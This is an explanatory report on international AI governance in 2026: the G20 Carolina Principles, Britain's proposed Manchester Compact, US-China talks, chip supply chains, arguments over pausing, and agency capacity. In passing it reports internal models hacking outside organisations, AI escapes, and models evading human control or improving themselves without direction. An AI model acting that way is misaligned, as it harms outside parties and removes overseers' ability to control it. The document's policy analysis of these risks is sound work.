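All members of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles at a meeting of their technology ministers in North Carolina on 2 September 2026. The United States had proposed the principles. Business Standard reports that they are not binding. Under the principles, governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators for it, work closely with companies when vetting new technology, and consider what is lost when a useful product arrives late.

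China's signature shows that the two rivals can sign the same document, and Domino Theory saw some common ground in this. But the document commits neither of them to much on safety. Its commitments are mostly for governments to show restraint in regulating developers, and few limit what developers can do. Leaders are due to adopt it at their summit in Miami in mid-December.

Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, wants a different kind of agreement. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact with four parts. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

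A government could accept both texts. Britain already has an institute that tests models, so it would not need a new regulator for independent checks. The Carolina Principles also reserve new regulation for novel considerations, which the Center for American Progress suggests could leave room for rules about losing control of AI. The two texts would conflict over delay. An independent test is of little use if a company can release the model before the result is known, but under the Carolina Principles governments should weigh the drawbacks of holding a product back.

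The compact is still a proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham hopes for agreement by the leaders' summit in November 2027. He admitted that the world cannot wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

### Other groupings

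The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026, when governments received the UN scientific panel's report. It is the most inclusive forum because every member state can take part, but it is for discussion, and governments do not negotiate commitments there.

China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned in Shanghai. At its launch, Xi promoted openness, which many people took to mean open-weight models, and called for AI to remain "secure and controllable". In July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026). These countries may gain access to Chinese technology, but there is no sign yet that they have to test or limit anything in return.

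The United States leads a group with nearly the opposite purpose. In November it agreed with eight partners to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). This security agreement among friendly countries could help to enforce a later safety agreement if its members control important parts of the supply chain, but for now it gives Beijing another reason to suspect that American AI rules are aimed at China.

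The table grades the main texts. None of them is binding.

| Agreement | Precision | Form | Who joined | Whether anyone can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Low | Joint declaration | 28 countries and the EU, with both rivals | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Some planned projects | Joint statement | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Outsiders can see whether the projects happen |
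| Nuclear statement, 2024 | High on the decision it covers, silent on method | Published by both sides | United States and China | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Low | Joint statement | About 60 countries, without the United States and Britain | No |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Low | Joint declaration | More than 80 countries, with both rivals | No |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | Moderate | Endorsed text, awaiting leaders | All G20 members | Partly, because laws and regulators are public |
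| Incident channel, September 2026 | Low, with "incident" undefined | Published by both sides | United States and China | Each side can test the line but not see what the other leaves out |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Varies between accounts | One side's oral report | United States and China | No |
| Manchester Compact | Four aims, with standards to follow | Proposal | Nobody yet | Independent experts would check developers |

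The easiest of these promises to check is the Carolina Principles' advice against new regulators, because a government cannot create one in secret.

### Which other countries would have to join

A hotline needs only two countries, although the Australian case shows that an accident can easily affect a third. A limit on how AI is used with nuclear weapons would ideally cover every country that has them. The American-Chinese statement does not cover Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, and AI could mislead their commanders too.

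A testing commitment needs to include every country whose developers can release a model near the frontier. Closed models are easier to deal with because a government can ask the company to withdraw one. An open-weight model spreads everywhere at once, so a single country outside the commitment can undo much of its effect. The strongest open-weight models are currently Chinese, so China's participation is essential. France and the United Arab Emirates would matter more if their developers caught up.

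A limit on AI development that inspectors check by counting chips would need the cooperation of the countries in the chip supply chain. The most important are Taiwan, which makes the chips, the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them, and South Korea, which is home to two of the three makers of fast memory. Japan supplies essential materials and equipment. Countries that rent out computing power would also have to report who uses it, or a developer could avoid the limit by moving its work there.

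No existing forum fits this list. The G20 includes South Korea, Japan, France and the European Union, but Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates are not members, and the Netherlands is represented only through the European Union. Taiwan is the hardest to include, because China claims it as a province and would not sign a treaty with it as a state. However, Taiwan takes part in Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summits under the name Chinese Taipei and belongs to the World Trade Organization as a customs territory, and a safety agreement could use a similar formula. Alternatively, the United States could obtain production records from Taiwanese manufacturers under a separate arrangement.

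Bridge countries such as the Netherlands, whose research ties to both rivals are strengthening, could host talks or supply neutral inspectors. But a country gains more influence over an agreement by controlling something others need, as the Netherlands also does, than by co-writing papers.

### The arguments about slowing down

The Trump administration has given several reasons for not slowing down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September. He later argued that attacks using AI come from Chinese models and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. That argument leaves out the accidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer, in which their own internal models hacked outside organisations.

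Trump also worries about the economy. He told Fox News he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), he warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Yet after the summit he said he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety and would work on it together.

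If Beijing agreed to a pause that inspectors could verify, Bessent's first objection would no longer apply, but Trump's would, because even a verified pause would cost American companies money and prevent the United States from extending its lead. Trump believes that the country that wins in AI wins overall, so he may not want a pause on any terms that China could accept.

Beijing mainly objects that a slowdown in the name of safety could be a way of holding China back. In the week of the North Carolina meeting, China's state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as conditions for the September talks. Both governments would first have to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from technological competition, and the United States would have to prove that any rules apply equally to its own companies. CCTV also asked why Washington wanted China to restrict models and disclose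 risks before Washington had investigated firms such as Anthropic and subjected them to outside audits.

China has good reason to be suspicious, since a freeze at present levels would keep it behind, and the country proposing the freeze also denies it the best chips. But the post did suggest joint testing, and possibly regulation, of abilities that could cause serious harm. The Center for American Progress adds that China's leaders have a selfish motive to cooperate, because an uncontrolled AI that caused chaos in China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. They may fear American laboratories more than their own, which would give them an interest in American safeguards.

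The think tank believes that the United States has already met most of the second condition. State prosecutors are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. This assessment is generous, because the audits are more than a year away and the federal government has kept its own framework for reviewing models secret, although the think tank asked for published rules. The framework also exempts Chinese open-weight models, so in this respect the United States currently restricts its own developers more than China's.

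Some American developers want a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic said in 2026 that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace its work. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment (how well a model's aims match what people intend). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI's capabilities. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. One company can set an example, but its competitors keep working, so pacing needs coordination.

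Burnham begins with human control. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute was highly uncertain, but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. It had found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham concluded that elected governments have to decide how the technology develops. His four guardrails do not include a pause, which makes the compact easier for Washington to consider. But if AI began to improve itself without human direction, as he fears, a developer might have to stop to satisfy the first guardrail.

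### AI safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) proposes that the two countries act in parallel, each reducing the risks of its own AI because its own security requires it. This idea, which MacCarthy and Schonander borrowed, does not depend on an agreement between them. Sheehan argues that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now and should count as a bonus. Scientists do not yet know how to keep more powerful systems safe, so he thinks it matters more that both countries get better at building AI safely than that they do the same things.

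Talks would support this by letting the countries exchange methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as evading human control. Some of these methods also make models more capable, so Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary. Talks would also let the Americans learn from China, whose regulators have run mandatory registration and testing without, in his view, dramatically slowing innovation.

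Talks would also let each side see how seriously the other takes the danger. An American official cannot take a Chinese counterpart's word that they test for a risk, but a few hours of detailed questions often reveal whether someone has thought about the problem. Sheehan wants each side to gain confidence that the other understands the danger, even if neither trusts the other's intentions. Without that confidence, he expects leaders in both countries to assume that the other country is ignoring safety, and to race harder.

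He also opposes loosening export controls on chips in return for Chinese promises of more safety. He thinks China would do the work half-heartedly, and the problem is too difficult for that. This conflicts with the idea of rewarding compliance with access to chips, as the ozone treaty rewarded its members with trade. The disagreement is partly about the kind of commitment, because nobody can force a laboratory to do good safety research, but an inspector can count chips even if the country that owns them is unenthusiastic.

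MacCarthy and Schonander favor a similar sequence. They would start with technical advice on a short list of risks, and discuss red lines or limits on releasing models only after the two sides had rebuilt some trust. The Center for American Progress thinks there may be too little time for this and wants the two sides to discuss slowing AI development immediately.

The parallel approach works best where a country's own interest is enough to make it act. A government that fears a model could help terrorists has reason to test it whatever its rival does. The approach works badly for the prisoner's dilemma in Gan's model, because better knowledge of a rival's safeguards might weaken the temptation to go ahead but would not remove it. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may not be enough, and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

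### Who would carry out a commitment

If leaders reached an agreement, they would still need officials who could carry it out. Asia Society doubts that either country has such officials. A government would need to combine the skill to test models, authority over national security, knowledge of industry, diplomatic coordination and access to the top leaders. In both countries, the people who understand frontier models best have little power over them, and officials who do have that power often cannot evaluate a model.

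Most of the US government's AI expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The center has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but these are voluntary, and the center cannot stop a release. Its position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations. An executive order that month encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but it is also voluntary and focuses on hacking. The Department of Energy has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret environment since April 2024. Bessent leads the talks with China from the Treasury, where his staff is small and has little AI background.

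China spreads responsibility just as widely. The Cyberspace Administration approves AI services and controls what they publish online, while other ministries manage industrial policy, research and policing. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad but cannot direct any of these bodies. The China AI Safety and Development Association, sometimes treated as the counterpart of the American centre, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Some of its members carry out tests, but the association itself does not.

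This helps to explain why the Geneva talks produced so little. Asia Society says they ended mainly because diplomats and White House officials staffed them, without institutions that had both technical skill and authority over frontier models. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the American delegation as technical and the Chinese one as political. Both accounts may be right, since Washington can send people who understand the technology without sending anyone who can commit an AI company to anything.

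The shortage of capable agencies affects some commitments more than others. A president can order the armed forces to keep a human in charge of nuclear weapons without creating a new office. But the incident channel needs officials who can tell within hours whether an escape is serious, and a testing commitment needs institutions on both sides that can compare results. Asia Society expects a useful arrangement to take at least one or two years, starting with risks that both governments already recognise, such as hacking and biological misuse.

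The talks might speed up the creation of such institutions, since each government has to choose somebody to send. If China sent Zeng Yi, for example, who directs a safety institute, that would suggest Beijing wanted a serious discussion of safety. The American team would have to include testers from the Commerce Department's centre, who have so far had little serious contact with Chinese safety researchers.
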